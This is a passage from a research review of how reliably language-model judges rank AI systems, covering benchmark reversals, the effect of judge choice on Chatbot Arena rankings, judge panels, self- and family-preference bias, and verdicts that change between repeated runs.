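| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 5.43 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 5.20 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 4.25 |
| Start | 3.3 | 26.4 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 3.73 |

The scores from Qu and colleagues reverse 19 of the 36 pairs, about as many as a random order would. The starting model rises from last place to first, which would mean that all eight methods made it worse, and CPO rises from eighth to second. Pairs involving these two models account for 15 of the 19 reversals. Qu and colleagues decided that the new results might not be comparable with the old ones and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation.

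The new judge can't fully explain the difference. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on the same version of Arena-Hard, and only three pairs changed order, with one tie. Their starting model won 3.9% of its comparisons, or 7.8% counting ties as half-wins. Arena-Hard's triple weight for clear wins could raise that to about 14% at most, still far below 26.4%. The two teams probably generated the models' answers differently, for instance with a different chat format or length limit.

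The baseline doesn't seem to be the cause either. Qu and colleagues also ran the models on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, where the baseline is o3-mini. The ranking matched their first one, except that DPO and SimPO swapped places and two other models tied. But o3-mini is far too strong for these models, so seven of the nine scored between 0.5% and 2.3%.

On AlpacaEval, the scores from Pang and colleagues reverse only five of the 36 pairs, which gives a τ of 0.72. One of the five is SimPO against DPO, the comparison that the SimPO paper was about. SimPO originally led by 3.8 points and now trails by 2.6. For the models trained from Mistral 7B, SimPO's lead of 6.4 points also becomes a deficit of 0.8. SimPO stays ahead for the models trained from the stronger Llama 3 8B Instruct, where its lead grows from 4.4 points to 5.2.

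These reversals have several possible causes besides the judge. Pang and colleagues generated new answers, and their judge probably gave plain verdicts instead of the probabilities that AlpacaEval 2 uses by default, because each of their raw win rates equals a whole number of wins out of 805. The tie rule can also change the order. On Arena-Hard, DPO leads SimPO by 20.4% to 20.2% on outright wins, but SimPO leads by 32.5% to 31.2% when ties count as half-wins.

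### Tuning and repeated training

Judges can agree well on models trained from the same base if the models differ enough in quality. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, varying the learning rate and β, which controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Two judges, one from Alibaba and one from Google, ranked nine combinations of these settings by average result on four chat benchmarks. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion parameters it was −0.27, possibly because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart.

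Across 16 combinations of settings for the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst were about 295 rating points apart, which gives the best an 84.5% chance of beating the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's entire gain over the starting model, which was 176 points. A new method can therefore appear to beat DPO by far more than two points if its developers tune DPO badly.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned every method over at least six values of β and four learning rates. Many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse.

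The ranking of methods can also depend on the base model. In AlpacaEval results from Qu and colleagues, SimPO ranks first when the base model is Llama 3 8B, though DPO and two DPO variants score within half a point of it. With Qwen3 8B, SimPO ranks last of the four, 2.6 points behind the leader.

Even with the same settings, repeating the training changes the size of a gain. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares its method, GAPO, with SimPO over three training runs differing only in random seed. GAPO won each time, by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, but variation of this size could erase a one-point gain in a single run. Many papers train only once, and any standard errors they report may cover only the evaluation. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points, as large as many of the gains such papers report.

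Some papers choose a more relevant baseline. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares each trained model with the model it started from and averages the win rates from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A score above 50% means the judges, on average, preferred the trained model. Comparing two methods directly, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend, would take only 805 more judgments on AlpacaEval, or 1,610 if each pair is judged in both orders.

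## Judge choice: Chatbot Arena battles re-judged by five models

When GPT-4.1 rescored the SimPO models, the answers and probably the verdict format changed along with the judge, so the effect of the judge alone was unclear. Han and Kim changed only the judge, keeping the answers, prompt and scoring fixed. They had five models judge the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles and compared each judge's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from the human votes on those battles. Relative to the human ranking, two judges each reversed two of the 36 pairs of systems, two others each reversed six, and the fifth reversed fifteen, which is not far from a random order.

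### Five judges on the same battles

The battles come from votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept single-turn conversations in which the voter chose one of the two answers. They selected nine systems with many votes, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Of the 36 possible pairs, 33 had enough battles to include. Each judge read every battle with the answers in both orders, gave a short justification each time, and answered A, B or tie. Han and Kim combined the two verdicts using MT-Bench's tie rule. They had registered their hypotheses and frozen their analysis code before collecting these verdicts. The judging cost about $157.

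| Judge | τ with human ranking | Reversed pairs (of 36) | κ with votes | Agreement when judge names a winner | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 | 0.302 | 70% | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.266 | 69% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.217 | 64% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.202 | 63% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 | 0.052 | 54% | 22.1% |

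Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement percentages are estimates from κ and the tie rate, assuming voters chose the left and right answers equally often.

Han and Kim excluded battles that the voter had called a tie or "both bad", which made up about 27% of the battles left at that stage. The judges could still call ties, and each one counts as a disagreement with the voter. This lowers κ but doesn't explain why it is so low, since a judge with Haiku's tie rate could still reach a κ of 0.70 if it agreed with the voter on all the remaining battles. The judges called a tie in both answer orders on at most about 1% of battles, and nearly all their other ties came from verdicts that changed with the order.

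Based on earlier studies, Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with individual voters but still rank the systems much as the voters did, with a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.556 to 0.722. They departed from their registered plan by dropping a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because it would have required another hosting account. They made that decision after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. The prediction would have failed even with a perfect sixth judge, which would have raised the median only to 0.778.

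The gap between Haiku and Opus is less certain than it appears in the table, because the human ranking is noisy. With about 120 votes per pair, a win rate must be about nine points from 50% to be statistically significant. The voters had a significant preference on only 23 of the 33 pairs. Opus and Sonnet each had the opposite preference, also significant, on just two of those 23, so most of their reversals probably involve close pairs.

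Luna's disagreement with the voters is much clearer. A judge that picked winners at random would show a significant preference on about one of the 23 pairs. Luna showed one on 14, so its choices weren't random, and on seven of those pairs it preferred the system that voters liked less. It rated Anthropic's systems far higher than the voters did, and the voters had placed the three Claude models last. Han and Kim mention a possible cause, which is that Luna ran with its reasoning turned off. Haiku also ran without reasoning and tied for the best τ, so turning reasoning off doesn't make every judge unreliable.

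None of these figures measures whether a judge was right. The cheap models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the voters more often than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they can't test this with their data.

### Accurate verdicts and accurate rankings

Flash-Lite disagreed with the voter on about 30% of the battles in which it named a winner, but it reversed the order of only two pairs of systems. This is possible because a ranking depends on which systems benefit from a judge's errors as well as on how many errors the judge makes.

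Suppose system A's answer is better than system B's on 60% of prompts. One judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, at random. It gives A a win rate of 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so A still ranks first if there are enough prompts. A second judge makes half as many errors, 15%, but all of them favour B. It gives A a win rate of 45%, which wrongly ranks B first.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) measured such biases across 48 judges. Forty of these were ten language models, each used with four scoring formats, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to Arena-Hard's first 500 prompts. The paper compared the resulting rankings with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts.

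The ten best judge models, each with its best format, had a τ of 0.78 to 0.83 with the human ranking, so they reversed about 9% to 11% of pairs. Several reward models with 8 billion parameters did as well as much larger language models. Judges that were good at picking the better of two answers did not always produce a good ranking.

To measure a judge's bias toward a system, Gera and colleagues took the system's win rate against each opponent according to the judge, subtracted its win rate according to voters, and averaged the differences. Many judges had the same biases. Most overrated Athene-70B, an open model, and often ranked it first. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank across the judges' rankings was 38th. Judges whose biases varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings. The correlation between this variation and ranking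 quality was −0.56.

Many judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. When voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This kind of exaggeration preserves the ranking and can make differences visible on fewer prompts.

Han and Kim found similar benefits with their two best judges. For each of the 23 clear pairs, they repeatedly sampled battles and checked whether each sample favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. With 25 verdicts per sample, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the full human vote at least 95% of the time on 22 pairs, while samples of 25 human votes did so on only 15. But Opus fell short of 95% on eight pairs and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

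Gera and colleagues also compared the effects of the judge model, the scoring format and the method of combining scores. After allowing for the other factors, the judge model explained 81% of the variation in τ and the format 51%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because each is calculated separately. The method of combining scores (mean, median, win rate or Bradley–Terry strength) made no significant difference. Ties were common because the judges often reused the same few scores, and the win-rate method gave no credit for them. The result is therefore some evidence that the tie rule mattered less than the judge.

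Comparing each answer with a baseline answer from the March 2023 GPT-4 gave an average τ of 0.71, lower than the 0.75 from scoring each answer on its own from 0 to 100. GPT-4o was an exception and did well with the baseline.

### Confirming a result with another provider's judge

Someone without human votes might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku (Anthropic), Luna (OpenAI) and Flash-Lite (Google). Two judges confirm a conclusion about a pair of systems if both significantly prefer the same one. The table shows the results for the 23 pairs with a clear human preference.

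| Source of the conclusion | Same as voters | Opposite | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 | 1 | 15 |

Precision is the share of conclusions that match the voters'. It averaged 0.80 for the three single judges and 0.90 for the three combinations, a significant improvement that supported the registered hypothesis. All of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not raise precision, because they already agreed on every pair, including the one where both differed from the voters.

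The value of a second judge therefore depended on which judge came first. Adding Haiku to Luna removed six of Luna's seven conclusions that contradicted the voters and none of the seven that matched. Adding Luna to Haiku removed 15 of Haiku's conclusions that matched the voters and kept the only one that didn't. The two judges reached the same conclusion on only 35% of the pairs.

Han and Kim point out that a user can't tell from a confirmed conclusion whether both judges are reliable. Two judges that confirm each other on only eight of 23 pairs clearly have different preferences, but the number of confirmations doesn't show which judge agrees more closely with the voters, or whether either is right.

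### Majority votes and panels

Han and Kim also combined all five judges by majority vote, counting ties as abstentions. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.778 with the human ranking, below the 0.889 of Haiku and Flash-Lite. On the 23 clear pairs, the majority verdict matched the voters' on 20, differed on one and was inconclusive on two.

A majority vote works best when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine judges from seven developers. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth this many independent votes:

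k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. That rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other datasets, including pairwise comparisons from RewardBench, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, because the average error correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one. More elaborate vote weighting also made little difference. Many of Gera's judges shared biases, which suggests a similar problem for rankings, since a panel of judges that all overrate Athene-70B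 would overrate it too.

These results are consistent with the usual case for panels, which Verga and colleagues made in 2024. As Kohli explains, Verga and colleagues compared their panel with an average judge. Kohli's own panel also beat its members' average, which was 67.5% on the first dataset, and Han and Kim's panel of five judges beat its members' average τ of 0.66. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best. Labelling a small set of comparisons by hand may be a better use of effort, because it can show which judge fits the task.

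It is harder to tell whether Han and Kim's judges made the same mistakes. When Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each battle had only one voter, and a vote for the answer most people would have rejected makes every judge look wrong at once. By a rough calculation, such votes could explain the whole excess if they made up a little over a quarter of the total. That share is plausible, given how often the graduate students who relabelled Arena battles disagreed with the original voters.

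### Cases in which the judge mattered less

Other studies found that changing the judge made little difference. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from the exams that select Brazil's magistrates. Four judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked each answer from 0 to 10 against the official marking scheme. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the judges' rankings, was 0.984. Identical rankings would score 1, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Between any two judges, τ was 0.897 to 0.945, which means they ordered 7 to 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently. Dropping any one judge moved no model more than two places in the combined ranking.

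These figures compare judges with one another, while Han and Kim compared judges with people. Still, their results show that their judges disagreed with one another more than these did. Haiku's ranking differed from the human one on two of the 36 pairs and Luna's on fifteen, so the two judges must have ordered at least 13 pairs differently. The τ between them was therefore at most 0.28.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had seven models carry out tasks from real research projects, such as repairing a training script. A judge marked each result against a checklist of about 16 pass-or-fail items. Two judges, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 items (κ = 0.717). Alibaba's judge was more lenient, and most disagreements were items that it passed and DeepSeek's failed. This leniency affected the models' scores more than their order. On the 20 tasks used for this test,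 the two judges' rankings differed only in the order of one pair of neighbours (Spearman correlation 0.964).

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared pairwise rankings with a standard other than human taste. They took five benchmarks with known answers, such as school mathematics and factual questions, and removed the options from multiple-choice items. A judge then saw two models' answers, without the correct one, and chose the answer it was more confident was right. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to these choices and compared it with the ranking by accuracy. In their slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Remeli and Hardt put the agreement at a τ above 0.79. That holds for the average of each OpenAI judge, but not for every judge or benchmark:

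| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | GSM8K | BBH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

On MMLU-Pro, any of these judges gives a fairly good ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, replacing o3 with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the judge raises the number of reversed pairs from 5 to 23 out of 55. Phi-4 answers only 4.5% of these questions correctly itself, while o3 answers 59%. But GPT-OSS 20B answers only 4.9% and still gets a τ of 0.56, so the quality of a judge's ranking depends on more than whether it knows the answers.

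In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. These comparisons alone gave a ranking with a τ of 0.68, partly because less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer, which judges disliked. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one of two answers, o3's preference shifted strongly against that answer, but the effect disappeared when exactly one of the answers was correct. This preference about presentation happened to favour the more accurate models on these benchmarks, but it may not do so on Arena, where much weaker models are rare among the leaders.

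Differences in quality between the systems probably explain much of the contrast with Han and Kim. Average scores on Magis-Bench ranged from 1.82 to 6.97, so most pairs were easy to order. Its four judges disagreed mainly where scores were close. They all ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second, but placed GPT-5.1 anywhere from third to fifth. Brocai and Becker likewise argue that judges contradict themselves and disagree with people mostly on close pairs. The best judges in Gera and colleagues' study did well on open-ended prompts without a marking scheme, but they also had a wide range of systems to rank. Remeli and Hardt removed models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but this had little effect. On GSM8K, where they had removed the most models, restoring them lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82.

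Luna contradicted the voters even on pairs where they had a clear preference, so a wider range of systems wouldn't have fixed its ranking. A shared standard for judging answers might have helped. Magis-Bench and ARE-bench specify for every judge what a good answer must contain, and Remeli and Hardt's judges only had to decide which answer was correct. Han and Kim asked which answer "better serves the user's request", so each judge had to decide how much weight to give detail, tone and formatting. Agreement is lower still in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas. Its judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

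A marking scheme can also make judges agree on the wrong thing. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that their four judges might all reward formal, wordy answers or miss the same legal errors, and they have no human marks to check against. Answers written with access to the marking scheme scored 9.96 on average, so the judges did recognise answers that followed it. Nobody has yet separated the effect of a shared standard on agreement from that of a wide range of systems. Re-judging Han and Kim's battles with a checklist for each prompt would test this directly.

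## Judges that favour their own and related models

A leaderboard that uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge may also rank GPT-4 Turbo and other OpenAI models. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) compared model judges with human voters and found that the judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than the voters did.

The 70% excess is relative. If voters chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model, acting as judge, would choose its own in 68%. The excess can't be this large for a model that voters already choose more than 59% of the time, because the judge's rate would exceed 100%.

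A judge can also overrate its own answers without favouritism. If it prefers long, careful answers, it will probably write them too, and it might rate the same answers just as highly if another model had written them. Either way, the judge's own system ends up higher in the ranking than voters would put it. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because length control can correct a preference for long answers but not a preference for the judge's own way of reasoning.

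### Telling preference from quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may be right that they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) test this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using questions with checkable answers. When only one of two answers is correct, a judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate only if that answer is the correct one. Much of the self-preference they found in capable models was legitimate in this sense.

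Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, the reason may not be that it wrote the answer. A judge that got a question wrong will probably still judge that answer correct when grading it, and it might accept the same mistake from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared judges' votes for themselves with their votes for another model. Only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

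Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) uses gold judgments as a stand-in for quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) points out a weakness in simply comparing a judge's scores with outside scores. A judge that scores every model generously will score its own answers higher than people do, so it will look biased toward itself.

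Researchers can also test for self-preference without human labels by having several judges rate the same answer. If the judge that wrote the answer rates it higher than the others do, the answer's quality can't explain the difference. But this method can't detect a preference that all the judges share, so it can't show how much their ratings differ from people's.

### Regression on human scores

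Spiliopoulou and colleagues, then at Amazon Web Services, had nine models from four developers answer 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored every answer on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored the same answers. The researchers then fitted this regression:

judge's score = c + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

The term c covers the judge's general leniency and differences between the criteria, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same developer did. At equal human-rated quality, γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives answers from other models by the same developer.

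GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. These effects are small, but so were the gaps between systems, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about the size of the self-bias.

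Noise in the human scores could produce some of this bias. The annotators' average Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. By a standard formula, the average of three such scores has a reliability of about 0.54. That would shrink the estimated β to about half its true value. If the true β were 0.8 and a judge's own answers were 0.05 better than the others, the estimated γ would include nearly 0.02 that came from better quality, not bias.

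Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect human scores can inflate their estimates. Their results held when they replaced the human scores with scores from other models, none of which had answers in the comparison. Controlling for length also changed the results little. Noise in the human scores may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

### Four families judging one another

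Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference without human scores, using four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both answer orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study does not measure self-preference in the strict sense.

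A good way to measure bias is to compare the support one family's answers get from their own family's judge with the support they get from the other three judges. Subtracting a single judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own is a more obvious method, but it makes strong families look biased. In the table, support is a family's average win rate against the other three families, in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

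| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Obvious measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The obvious measure makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair, although both favour their own family by 7.6 points. The reason is clearer if judge j's support for family c is written as:

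support = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j,c)

Here b is the family's strength and g is the judge's specific preference for that family. With four families, the obvious measure equals 4/3 × (b + g) and the better one equals 4/3 × g. The factor of 4/3 arises because each judge's total support is fixed, so more support for one family means less for the others.

The average lift is 6.7 points. A related judge adds about 5 points compared with a neutral one, and the other 1.7 points arise because the three other judges favour their own families, which lowers the win rate they give this family.

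The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for each family's strength, the length of the answers and similarity of style. They also had people label a sample of comparisons, and adding those labels to the regression hardly changed the result. The size of the effect is less certain. It falls to 3.7 points without Qwen's judge, and 72 variants of the analysis produced estimates from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

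Position bias probably hides some of the preference. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55% of pairs when the answer order changed, and the Gemma judge did so on 79%. Random errors alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently in each order, reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Reversed pairs count as ties, so they add nothing to the measured preference. On the pairs judged consistently, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs overrepresent the more consistent judges, and Awuni and colleagues don't treat the figure as a corrected estimate.

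Judges may favour their own family's answers partly because the text is familiar. They assigned each token in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' answers. Adding token probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the qualities that make an answer better might also make its text more probable to the judge.

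An earlier explanation is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked the strength of a judge's self-preference to its ability to recognise its own writing. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that self-preference could arise without recognition, because a judge checks an answer by, in effect, answering the question again, and two runs of the same model are likely to agree.

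### Three measures of a medical judge's bias

Self-preference was larger in a study with newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, two from each. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, from 0 to 5, and ranked them from best to worst, without being told which model had written each one.

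On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. Each answer was ranked against seven others, so this amounts to winning 17 more of every 100 head-to-head comparisons. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not remove the bias. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

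Ansari and colleagues report three measures, and the judge that looks most biased can depend on which one a reader picks. Rank bias is the 1.22-place measure. Score bias compares scores in the same way. The own-answer win rate is how often a judge ranks its answer above a rival's. These invented judges show how the three can disagree:

| Judge | Rank from others | Rank from itself | Rank bias | Own-answer win rate | Score from others | Score from itself | Score bias |
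|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 | 97% | 4.5 | 4.7 | +0.2 |
| L | 4.5 | 2.9 | +1.6 | 73% | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| M | 6.5 | 5.7 | +0.8 | 33% | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |

K has the highest win rate, but mainly because its answers are good. L moves itself up the most places, yet its score bias is negative because it scores every model harshly. M has the largest score bias, though some of it may only be leniency. Of the three measures, rank bias best shows the effect on a ranking, but it understates bias in a judge whose answers already rank near the top, because they can rise only a few places.

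### When a bonus changes a rank

Suppose five systems face the same unrelated baseline, and a judge adds four percentage points to the win rate of any system from its own developer. The table gives win rates in percent, with ranks in brackets.

| System | Unrelated judge | Judge related to S | Judge related to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 64 (1) | 64 (1) | 64 (1) |
| Q | 52 (2) | 52 (3) | 52 (2) |
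| R | 50 (3) | 50 (4) | 50 (3) |
| S | 49 (4) | 53 (2) | 49 (4) |
| T | 36 (5) | 36 (5) | 40 (5) |

The bonus moves S from fourth place to second, because Q and R are less than four points ahead of it. The same bonus does not change the rank of T, which trails by 13 points. Two systems from the judge's developer would both get the bonus and keep their relative order.

Using a baseline from the judge's developer doesn't cancel the bonus. The judge would then favour the baseline against the four unrelated systems, lowering each one's win rate by about four points, while S would stay at 49% and still rank second. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and baseline, other OpenAI models could have had this advantage over other developers' models. Using more prompts would make S's undeserved lead look more certain without correcting it.

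The four model families in the study by Awuni and colleagues score closely enough that a judge's preference for its own family can change their order. Averaged over all four judges, Qwen has 56% support, Llama 52%, Gemma 48% and Yi 44%. If each judge's bonus to its own family comes equally from the other three, Gemma would be level with Qwen at the top under the Gemma judge, and Yi would rise from last place to about level with Llama under the Yi judge. The order would stay the same under the Qwen and Llama judges.

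Leading systems are often even closer in score. Awuni and colleagues' 6.7-point lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. They intend this only as a comparison of scale, since the lift comes from a different measure, and the bonus can reorder two neighbours only if the judge is related to one and not the other.

### Where the effect is small or absent

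Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama or Mistral judges. Llama also had the smallest lift in the four-family panel. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging with smaller models at full numerical precision, the effects for Llama and Qwen were no longer clearly different from zero.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

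A judge can also be badly biased toward another developer's models. In the Arena battles that Han and Kim re-judged, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's systems, a bias that a check for family preference alone would have missed.

### Excluding related judges or averaging a panel

The simplest precaution is to use a judge whose developer has no system in the ranking. This removes the bias towards related models but not the judge's other biases, and it may rule out the best judges.

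A panel can instead drop the related judges from each comparison. This keeps more verdicts, but different systems face different judges. For example, if one system's remaining judges give inconsistent verdicts more often than a rival's, that system's win rate is closer to 50%.

Averaging verdicts across a balanced panel of judges works especially well against family preference. When Gemma meets Llama, each family's judge favours its own model, so the two bonuses largely cancel. On the four-family study's estimates, Gemma would keep an advantage of about one point because its judge's bonus is larger. A system with no related judge on the panel would lose a little over one point against each of the four families, compared with about five if the rival family's judge decided alone.

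Family preference is a better reason to use a panel of judges than the usual one. Judges from different model families favour different models, so their preferences can partly offset each other, whereas Kohli found that judges share many of their other mistakes.

The make-up of the panel still affects outcomes. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge was related to one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Some of that difference has causes other than favouritism. A panel made up only of Gemma judges differed from the balanced one on 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because those judges tended to pick whichever answer came first.

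If human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias and subtracting it from the judge's scores. The estimate has to come from tasks similar to those being judged, because most of the judges they tested favoured themselves more on open questions than on summaries.

Judges can also favour models from other developers. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. Excluding judges by developer won't catch this bias unless the student's developer discloses where its training data came from.

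## Repeat runs: the same judge ten times on the same answers

Running the same judge again on the same two answers can produce a different verdict. So when a ranking moves after a change of judge, baseline or tie rule, some of the movement may be noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this noise by running four judges ten times each with nothing changed.

Developers usually try to prevent such noise by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Verdicts can still change between runs, and Ayyagari suggests three likely causes but did not test them. Rounding errors can depend on how many requests a server processes together, some models route text through different internal components depending on other users' requests, and a provider may send a repeated request to different hardware.

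### How often verdicts flip

The ten systems were three Gemini models, three Claude models and four open models from Meta and Alibaba. Each system answered every prompt once, and the judges judged those same stored answers in every run. On AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard, the judge compared each answer with the benchmark's usual baseline and output A, B or tie. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer separately from 1 to 10.

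The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison, averaged over all comparisons. For MT-Bench, verdicts differ when two systems' scores on a first-turn question reverse order between runs, or when the scores tie in only one of the runs.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
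| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Most verdicts were the same in all ten runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives the flip rate of 4.9%. The disagreement rate on comparisons with changing verdicts is between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differ mainly in how many such comparisons they have. A nine-to-one split gives a disagreement rate of 20% and an even split gives 56%, which means that many of these comparisons split nearly evenly.

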